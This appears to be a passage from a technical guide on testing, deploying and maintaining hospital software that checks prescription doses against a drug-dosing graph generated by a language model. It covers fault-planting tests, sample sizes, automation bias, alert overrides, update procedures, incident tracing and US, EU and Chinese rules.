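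Kimi found the most problems overall, but DeepSeek did better on usage and dose (79% against 74%). A hospital that chose a model by its overall score would not have picked the best one for checking doses. The main score also left out false alarms, so a model that flagged everything could have scored very well.

### Planting wrong entries

A builder can test whether an error in the graph would reach a patient by deliberately changing some entries in a separate copy and running the same orders through both versions. If the system flags an overdose with the correct entry but passes it with the faulty one, the later safeguards have failed to catch that error.

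In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) used a similar method to test language models that check an AI agent's work in electronic health records. She made 416 faulty copies of correct cases, each with one fault, such as a tenfold dose error or a changed unit, and 60 copies with harmless edits. Each model's score was the share of faulty copies it flagged minus the share of correct originals it flagged.

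When the models saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged more than half of the correct cases and flagged faulty copies no more often. Without the subtraction, these indiscriminate alarms would have counted as successful detection of faults. When the models saw the full record, five of the six flagged all nine tenfold overdoses, but MedGemma, a model with medical training, missed four.

For a dosing graph, each planted fault needs an order that exposes it. The examples below use doses from earlier sections.

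| Change to the copied graph | Test order | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Losartan, children: maximum of 14 mg/kg a day instead of 1.4 | 56 mg a day for a 20 kg seven-year-old | Flag |
| Levothyroxine, up to 3 months: milligrams instead of micrograms | 500 micrograms a day for a 4 kg baby | Flag |
| Losartan, adults with a history of liver impairment: entry deleted | Starting dose of 50 mg for such a patient | Flag |
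| Rosuvastatin: the dose for homozygous disease filed under heterozygous | 20 mg a day for a nine-year-old with heterozygous disease | Flag |
| Rosuvastatin: "once daily" reworded as "every 24 hours" | 10 mg a day for the same child | Pass |

The last change is harmless, so an alert there would mean that the software reacts to wording instead of dose.

Planted faults test whether the system catches an error, but they don't measure how many errors the real graph contains. To measure the effect of the real errors, the builder should run the same prescriptions through four versions of the system: the language model alone, the model with the reference text, the system with the generated graph, and the system with a graph that pharmacists have corrected. The difference in results between the two graph versions is the harm done by errors in the model's entries. Pharmacists need to correct only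 the entries that the test prescriptions use, which keeps the work manageable.

### Choosing and marking the prescriptions

The software should give the dose its own verdict, even when the drug fails the indication check. The system should get credit only for identifying the right problem. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can change the result. A language model without a reference text flagged all 206 patients who had a medication problem, but its output was fully correct, including what to do about the problem, for only 47% of the 277 patients in the study.

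Some test orders should lack information that the dose depends on, such as a child's weight. For these orders, the software should report that it cannot reach a verdict. The test report should also state how often the software reached no verdict on complete orders, because software that never reaches a verdict makes no false approvals.

A random sample of prescriptions would include too few orders for children and for rare drugs. If 5% of a hospital's orders are for children and 5% of those have a wrong dose, 1,000 random orders would include two or three wrong doses for children. The builder should sample these groups more heavily, report each one separately, and weight the results when calculating an overall rate. Suppose the system passes 10% of the wrong doses for children and 2% of those for adults, and children account for a tenth of all wrong doses. The weighted overall rate is 2.8%,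 while a simple average would give 6%.

The pharmacists who write the answer key should not see the system's output or anything retrieved from the graph. In the NHS study, the clinician reviewed each patient with the system's findings on screen and agreed with the system about whether there was a problem for 95.7% of patients. Normand and colleagues then ran the system ten more times on each patient and found that its verdict often changed. Only 63% of the patients it had originally cleared stayed clear in a repeat run. From these rates they calculated an expected agreement with the clinician of only 87.8%. They attribute the gap of about eight percentage points to the output influencing the clinician.

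Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a better procedure on 213 real prescriptions in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*. Two supervising pharmacists judged every prescription independently, without seeing any results, and a more senior colleague settled disagreements. The system they tested looks up package-insert text by drug code and gives it to a language model. On its own, the system flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions and 15 of the 151 appropriate ones.

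Only 11 of those prescriptions had a wrong dose, and only 12 were for children. A system that caught all 11 could still miss about a quarter of wrong doses in the long run. In Liu and colleagues' sample, 29% of prescriptions were inappropriate and about 80% of alerts were correct. They calculated that only 35% of alerts would be correct if 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate.

Afterwards the panel rechecked the prescriptions that it had accepted but a reviewer or the system had flagged, and found three more that were inappropriate. This recheck was useful, but it could not find errors that the panel, the reviewers and the system had all missed. A builder should also have the panel recheck a random sample of the other accepted prescriptions. The answer key also needs a category for doses that one respected reference allows and another does not, so that the system is not marked wrong for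 following the hospital's chosen source.

Language models can give different answers for the same order, so the builder should run each order several times. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* used 91 prescribing errors and collected three responses for each case. If the system passes a dangerous order in one run out of three, the report should list the failure even though the other two runs were correct.

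The report should also group false approvals by the harm they could cause. Ghafouri sorted errors into four levels, from no plausible effect on the patient to permanent harm or death. She assigned the levels by rule, and no clinician reviewed them. A hospital should have pharmacists assign the levels before the test, when nobody knows which errors the system will miss.

### How many wrong doses the test needs

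How precisely a test measures the false-approval rate depends on the number of wrong doses it includes, not the total number of prescriptions. If a test includes 59 wrong doses and the system approves none of them, we can rule out a false-approval rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, using the same formula as for sampling entries.

But a test that allows no mistakes would fail many good systems. A system that approves only 2% of wrong doses has a 30% chance of catching all 59. A larger test can allow a few mistakes and still rule out a false approval rate of 5%. If the test uses 234 wrong doses and allows at most six false approvals, a system with a true rate of 5% would pass about 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 2% would pass 81% of the time.

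The standard should be stricter for dangerous errors. The limits below are an example, and each hospital should set its own before the test.

| Likely harm if the patient took the dose | Wrong doses in the test | False approvals allowed | Rate ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent harm or death | 149 | 0 | 2% or more |
| Temporary harm that needs treatment | 234 | 6 | 5% or more |
| No harm, or extra monitoring only | 76 | 3 | 10% or more |
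| Total | 459 | | |

The test also needs acceptable doses, to measure false alarms. If about 5% of them trigger an alert, roughly 460 acceptable orders are enough to measure that rate to within two percentage points. Together with the unacceptable doses, that makes about 920 orders. The hospital needs a separate set for each group it wants to judge, so testing adults and children separately takes 1,840 orders. If two pharmacists each spend five minutes on every order, writing the answer key takes about 307 hours of pharmacist time.

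None of the prescription tests described here had enough wrong doses. Liu and colleagues' test had 11, and the paediatric chatbot study had 20, counting wrong frequencies. The competition prescriptions had 94 problems with usage or dose. Rx Strategist's test cannot have had more than 33 wrong doses.

Collecting 459 wrong doses from ordinary practice would take more than 9,000 orders if one in 20 were wrong, and nearly 46,000 if one in 100 were. A quicker way is to change the doses in real orders and add any genuine errors from the hospital's incident reports. Some of the altered doses should be only slightly above the limit, because a set made up of tenfold errors would be too easy to catch.

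These calculations assume independent results. If ten test orders use the same losartan entry, one mistake in that entry can cause ten false approvals, so the ten orders provide little more information than one. The simplest solution is to use each graph entry in only one test order. Where that isn't possible, the analysis should treat orders that share an entry as a group.

Comparing the system's verdicts with the generated graph and with the corrected graph requires a separate sample size calculation. Suppose that on 10% of orders only the corrected graph leads to the right verdict, and on 5% only the generated graph does. A test would need about 470 orders to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, so the set of 920 is large enough.

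### Running silently beside normal practice

A system that passes should next run on live prescriptions without showing its verdicts to the doctors and pharmacists who handle them. Ryzhenko and colleagues propose this for their own system, after a test on past patient records. A silent run exposes problems that a prepared test set can miss, such as missing weights, misspelled drug names and diagnoses that match nothing in the graph. It also shows how many alerts staff would receive each day.

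To find false approvals, pharmacists have to review some of the orders that the system passed as well as those it flagged. If they check 3,000 randomly chosen passed orders and find no wrong doses, the rate among passed orders is probably below 0.1%. If the system passes 10,000 orders a day, it could still be approving up to ten wrong doses daily.

The reviewers should have the reference texts open and plenty of time. In the study by Liu and colleagues, junior pharmacists working without the system took 2.3 minutes per prescription and missed 28 of the 62 inappropriate ones. If reviewers missed the same share of wrong doses, finding none in 3,000 orders would rule out only wrong-dose rates above about 0.18%.

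The hospital also has to decide in advance what happens when the silent system flags a dangerous order that has passed the normal review. Someone outside that review should see the most serious alerts straight away and be able to stop the drug. The hospital should record these interventions, because the patient might otherwise have received the dose.

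## How to run the system and keep it correct

Once a system has passed its tests and its silent run, the hospital has to decide what the system may do with the results of its checks. The more it does without human review, the more harm a wrong entry can cause and the stronger the evidence has to be.

### Choosing a role

The most cautious choice is a silent second check. A pharmacist reviews every order as before, the software checks it afterwards, and a colleague looks at any order where the two disagree. The first pharmacist never sees the software's result, so has less reason to rely on it. The hospital needs to know only that the extra check finds wrong doses the normal review misses and that the colleague can handle the false alarms, and the silent run provides figures for both.

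If the software alerts the pharmacist during the review, its mistakes can change the pharmacist's decision, so measuring the software's accuracy alone is not enough. The hospital also needs to compare pharmacists working with and without the software, using test orders that include some the software gets wrong.

With automatic approval, no pharmacist sees an order that the software passes. The hospital in Chongqing already works roughly this way with hand-written rules. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 orders a day, 100 of them with a wrong dose. If the software approved 2% of the wrong doses, two a day, or about 730 a year, would go straight to dispensing. Ruling out a false-approval rate above 0.1% would take a test with about 3,000 wrong doses and no misses, and no published test comes close. A hospital that still wants automatic approval could restrict it to entries that two pharmacists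 have checked, for drugs where a moderate overdose does little harm.

### Pharmacists working with a model

In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, six pharmacists in Singapore reviewed complex fictional patients from 16 specialties. Each pharmacist did some cases alone and others with written advice from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They correctly identified 46% of the errors when working alone and 61% when they had the model's advice. The model by itself identified 51%. With so few pharmacists, the differences between the three were not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

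The model alone caught 52% of the errors that could cause serious harm, and pharmacists using the model caught 66%. But wrong doses were the only type of error that pharmacists caught less often with the model's help, 43% of the time compared with 52% without it.

The researchers note that the model had learned from general text, not curated dosing guidelines. They also tried giving it the hospital's drug monographs, but Claude's accuracy barely changed (49%), so they used the version without them. The drop is therefore weak evidence about a checked dosing graph and could be chance, but it suggests that unreliable dose advice may be worse than none.

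Liu and colleagues got a much better result with their package-insert system. Two junior pharmacists found 61 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions with it, up from 34 without it. They also found all 11 wrong doses, up from 5, and their average time per prescription roughly halved, to 1.1 minutes.

The pharmacists judged the alerts less well, accepting 5 of the system's 15 false alarms and dismissing one correct alert. A larger gap in the evidence is that the pharmacists never had to catch a bad prescription the system had passed, because it missed none. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the time saved to the system picking out suspect prescriptions in advance, and warn that busy staff may look less closely at the rest. They recommend regular audits of prescriptions the system did not flag.

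### How people respond to wrong advice

People tend to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This tendency, called automation bias, persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) studied 30 US pharmacists in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. The pharmacists compared a photograph of dispensed pills with a reference picture, a task that involved no dosing. Half saw only the AI's advice, and the other half also saw how confident the AI was. The researchers deliberately lowered the AI's accuracy from 98% to 79%.

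| Situation | No AI | Plain advice | Advice with confidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI rightly rejects them | 81.2% correct | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Right pills, AI wrongly rejects them | 94.6% correct | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong pills, AI wrongly accepts them | – | 76.7% correct | 83.3% |

The last row corresponds to a false approval. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's confidence protected pharmacists in this situation, but each pharmacist saw only two such cases. Each group made 30 of these decisions, so the percentages correspond to 23 and 25 correct decisions, a difference too small to base a design choice on.

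Doctors usually notice an extreme dose. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward dosing advice that was sometimes dangerous. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those where they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. All the unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the result. A starting dose of twice the correct amount would be harder to spot.

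Showing the source of advice makes it more convincing even when the advice is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions and then saw a model's answer with citations. When they were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a supporting citation and 35% of the time with one.

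An entry in a dosing graph can be wrong even if its quotation is genuine, like the losartan entry that leaves out the lower dose for dehydrated adults. The software should therefore show the sentences around the quotation and a link to the full text, so that the pharmacist has a chance to see the missing condition.

False alarms also reduce pharmacists' trust. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 pharmacists rated their trust in a similar pill-checking tool from 0 to 100 after every decision. When the tool wrongly rejected the right pills, trust fell about two points more if the tool interrupted a correct decision than if its advice was on screen from the start. Most dose alerts interrupt in this way. This difference is small, but a pharmacist may see many false alarms in a day.

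### Overridden alerts

Staff override most medication alerts. For drug interactions, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives override rates of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. It also describes an academic hospital where staff received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts.

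Doctors seem to act on dose alerts more often. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed about 2.56 million prescriptions from one year at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai that uses a rule-based system. The system flagged 30,734 for dose or frequency. Doctors stopped 68% of these and issued the other 9,906 anyway.

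Mometasone, a nasal spray, had a large effect on that figure. It accounted for 17,729 dose alerts, and 85% of them stopped the prescription. Without the spray, the figure falls to about 44%.

What the doctor had to do in response to an alert made an enormous difference.

| Alert level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the order or give a reason | 54% |
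| Mandatory | Revise the order | 97% |

These figures cover all types of problem, and the hospital presumably kept the mandatory level for the clearest ones. Even so, reminders are hardly worth showing if doctors issue 99% of the prescriptions anyway. But a mandatory alert based on a wrong entry could force a doctor to change a correct dose. A hospital should use the mandatory level only for entries that two pharmacists have approved, and should give doctors a number to call.

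The same hospital's pharmacists saw only 1,384 of the 123,914 flagged orders. If a pharmacist was online but did not answer within 30 seconds, the system issued the prescription. Reviews timed out 295 times, and 221 of those prescriptions were issued. When a dose could cause serious harm and the pharmacist does not answer in time, the system should hold the order and pass it to another pharmacist.

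Pharmacists can be right to override an alert. In Liu and colleagues' study, 10 of the 11 alerts that pharmacists dismissed were false. But overriding can become a habit, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes.

Suppose a system flags 90 of 100 wrong doses and pharmacists act on 95% of those alerts. They stop about 86 of the wrong doses. If false alarms lead them to act on only 60% of the alerts, they stop 54. A system that flags only 75 of the wrong doses, but has few enough false alarms that pharmacists still act on 95% of its alerts, would stop about 71.

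Staff can also bypass the check. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* found that hospitals with more pump alerts tended to use the pumps' stored dose limits less. The correlation was weak (−0.24) and does not show which caused the other.

Each month a pharmacist should review a sample of overridden dose alerts and record whether the graph entry was wrong, the lookup returned the wrong entry, or the doctor dismissed a valid warning. The review should start with the entries whose alerts doctors override most often.

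### What goes wrong over time

Human-written rules fail too, and their failures show what to watch for. In early 2024, the system at the Shanghai hospital flagged two to four mometasone prescriptions a month for a wrong dose. Pharmacists revised the dose rule for children aged 3 to 11 on 15 April, and in May the system flagged 3,022. Unless doctors suddenly changed how they prescribed, the old rule had been passing many orders every month that the new one flagged. Tang and colleagues do not report whether any child was harmed.

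Other failures come from the codes a rule relies on. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions, some that caused false alerts and some that suppressed valid ones. A common cause was a list of routes that included routes by which the drug does not reach the bloodstream. With such a list, a rule about tablets might count a skin cream as the same treatment.

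*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that used a diagnosis from the patient's problem list, such as depression, instead of the admission diagnosis. A dosing system with that fault could retrieve the dose for a disease the patient is no longer being treated for.

Hospitals often fail to notice such faults. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis, cites a 2016 finding that malfunctions are widespread and that existing testing and monitoring do not catch them before they reach users.

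A generated graph can also go out of date in other ways. When a regulator approves a drug for younger children, the graph may still record "source gives no dose" for them, or the new age band may overlap an old one. When a manufacturer withdraws a dose, the new label contains nothing to extract, so a program that only adds and changes entries will keep the old dose indefinitely.

Stored entries do not change when a new language model comes out, so the hospital does not need to regenerate them for that reason alone. But if a model also matches diagnoses or writes verdicts, a new one may behave differently on the same entries. The hospital should keep using one exact model version and repeat the whole-system test before switching to another. If an outside company runs the model, the contract should require notice before the company changes or retires it.

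### How to update the graph

In Liu and colleagues' system, each drug has its own database record, so staff can change a dose by editing one record, without retraining the model. It is harder to identify which records need editing and to check each edit. The following procedure covers both.

1. **Number everything.** Every release of the graph gets a version number, and so does every entry. The entry also records the edition of its source and the versions of the model, prompt and extraction program.
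2. **Watch the sources.** A program regularly downloads each reference text and compares it, section by section, with the stored copy.
3. **Extract only the sections that changed.** The model can read the whole text for context, but the program accepts new entries only from the changed sections. If a full rerun altered even 1% of 10,000 entries for no good reason, pharmacists would have 100 needless changes to review.
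4. **Compare old and new entries field by field.** The program lists every dose that was added, changed or lost, along with all other entries for the same drug, because a change to a kidney warning can affect the main dose.
5. **Get a pharmacist's signature.** The new entries go through the same checks as the original ones, and two pharmacists sign changes in the high-risk groups.
6. **Replay recent orders.** The program runs the past month's orders through the old and new versions and lists every verdict that differs.
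7. **Release the new version and keep the old one.** Staff can then go back quickly if something goes wrong. For the first few weeks, someone checks the number of alerts for each changed entry.

The replay would have revealed the surge in mometasone alerts at the Shanghai hospital before it began. It also shows which alerts an update would remove. If hundreds disappear, a pharmacist should find out why before the release.

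The table shows the comparison in step 4 for an invented drug whose label has just changed.

| Patients | Old entry | New extraction | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 50 mg once daily | 50 mg once daily | The entry keeps its version number |
| Ages 10 to 17 | Maximum 20 mg a day | Maximum 40 mg a day | Two pharmacists check it before the higher limit takes effect |
| Ages 6 to 9 | Source gives no dose | 5–10 mg once daily | Two pharmacists check the dose and the age limits |
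| Adults with severe kidney impairment | 25 mg once daily | Nothing found | A pharmacist reads the whole label, and orders for these patients go to manual review |

In the last row, the manufacturer may have withdrawn the dose or moved it to another section, or the model may have missed it. If the program deleted the entry, the software might fall back on 50 mg. When a restriction disappears, the software should therefore keep enforcing it until a pharmacist decides whether to remove it. But it should immediately stop approving orders for a dose that the new label no longer supports.

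### When somebody finds a wrong entry

Suppose a pharmacist notices that the software has approved 56 mg of losartan a day for a seven-year-old who weighs 20 kg. The correct daily limit is 1.4 mg per kilogram, or 28 mg for this child, but the graph lists 14 mg per kilogram. The entry has been live for ten weeks. These numbers are invented.

The first step is to disable the entry, which should take minutes. The software then treats the dose as missing and sends every child's losartan order to a pharmacist. The hospital keeps the disabled entry for the investigation.

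Next, the hospital searches its log for every check that used this version of the entry. It finds 180 checks, for 74 children. A program reruns each check with the correct limit and finds eight orders, for five children, that the software should have flagged. Dispensing records show that a pharmacist had corrected one child's dose before dispensing the drug. The other four received too much, and two are still taking it.

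A pharmacist immediately calls the doctors of those two children, then the doctors of the other two children, who may need a check-up. The hospital tells the families, files an incident report and alerts any other hospital that uses the same graph. The manufacturer or hospital also reports to the regulator where the law requires it.

Then a pharmacist opens the label, corrects the limit to 1.4 and saves it as a new version. A second pharmacist signs it. The 56 mg order becomes a permanent test case that every future release must flag.

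The last step is to look for the same mistake elsewhere, which requires knowing how it happened. Here the stored quotation gives the correct dose, "1.4 mg/kg", so the model had copied it properly. The import program then read 1.4 as 14 because it ran on a server that expected decimal commas. The quotation test missed this because it ran before the import. The same import loaded 40 entries, and five others contained a decimal point. The hospital disables those five until a pharmacist has checked them, fixes the program, and moves the test to after the import.

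None of this is possible without the right records.

| Record | What it has to contain | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry history | Every version, its dates in use, the quotation, the programs involved and the signatures | Finding when and how 1.4 became 14 |
| Check log | The order, the entry and version used, the patient's age, weight and test results, and the verdict | Finding the 180 checks and recalculating them |
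| Action log | Who saw an alert and what they did | Finding out whether anyone had already intervened |
| Dispensing record | What the patient received, and until when | Identifying the four children |
| Release log | Which hospital ran which version of the graph | Warning other hospitals |

A missing entry is harder to trace because it can't appear in a check log. If the graph had lacked losartan's 25 mg dose for adults with a history of liver impairment, the hospital would have to search for all patients with that history whose orders passed under the general 50 mg entry. The log therefore has to store or link to all the patient details available at the time of the check, not just those used in the check.

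### US rules

In the United States, much depends on whether the pharmacist can review the reasons for a verdict. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains which software the agency regulates as a medical device. The guidance is not binding, but it interprets a law that is. Software falls outside the device rules if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
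- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a drug label.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation.

The FDA's examples of software outside its device rules include software that gives health professionals, including pharmacists, advice on a prescription drug that is consistent with the current version of its approved label. The agency says developers should keep this information up to date, display its source prominently and give users a way to get the latest version.

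A checker that shows the pharmacist the drug label, its edition, the patient details it used and any missing information could therefore qualify as a non-device. One that shows only "dose acceptable" would fail the fourth condition and count as a device. Automatic approval would probably fail the third condition, because the software would replace the pharmacist's judgment.

Unchecked entries are a problem even when the screen shows a source. The FDA expects reference information to be independently verified as "accurate, reliable, not omitting material information, and supported by evidence". An entry that is missing its kidney dosing limit does not meet this standard. In one of the FDA's examples, software that uses information nobody can trace to accepted sources still counts as a medical device.

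The agency does not accept that professionals can review the basis of urgent recommendations, because automation bias increases when they lack time to consider other information. Prescription review is not usually urgent, but Gui and colleagues give a figure of about 30 seconds per prescription, which leaves little time to read a label. A developer may need to test whether pharmacists use the sources on the screen.

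### EU rules

The European Union regulates dose-checking software mainly through its Medical Device Regulation, which already applies. The AI Act will add duties. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an outside body to assess it. The law firm expects this to cover most AI-based decision-support software. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may not be covered.

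The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament approved the delay in June 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems in other fields apply earlier, from 2 December 2027.

The amendments also exclude AI that serves only convenience or efficiency from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health. A dose checker is unlikely to qualify for this exclusion because its failure can let an overdose through. The details could still change, since the European Commission may limit AI Act duties that duplicate the device rules, and a December 2025 proposal would make the device rules the main framework.

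Unlike in the US, letting a clinician review the basis of a verdict does not exempt the software. The requirements for a high-risk system include transparency, human oversight, logging, risk management and monitoring after launch. Software whose reasoning a clinician cannot follow would have trouble meeting these requirements.

It is less clear how the AI Act treats a system in which a language model wrote the entries but ordinary code does all the checking. A builder should get legal advice before relying on any interpretation.

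### Who answers for a wrong entry

These rules determine what a manufacturer has to do before and after selling the software, but national liability law and the facts of the case determine who compensates an injured patient. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* distinguishes errors in the system itself from mistakes clinicians make because a screen is confusing. A wrong dose in the graph is a system error, and a pharmacist who sees only a plausible verdict has little chance of catching it.

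Chinese regulations have made pharmacists primarily responsible for prescription review since 2018, so they may be responsible even for prescriptions that the software doesn't show them. At the Shanghai hospital, pharmacists saw about 1% of the flagged prescriptions. A hospital should not hold pharmacists accountable for prescriptions that its software never shows them.

If a hospital buys a dosing graph, the contract should state who keeps the entries current, how quickly the supplier must disable a wrong one, and who pays for tracing the affected patients. If the hospital builds the graph itself, it takes on the supplier's tasks and possibly a manufacturer's legal duties. In either case, one named pharmacist should have the authority to switch off an entry at any hour, without waiting for a committee or the supplier.
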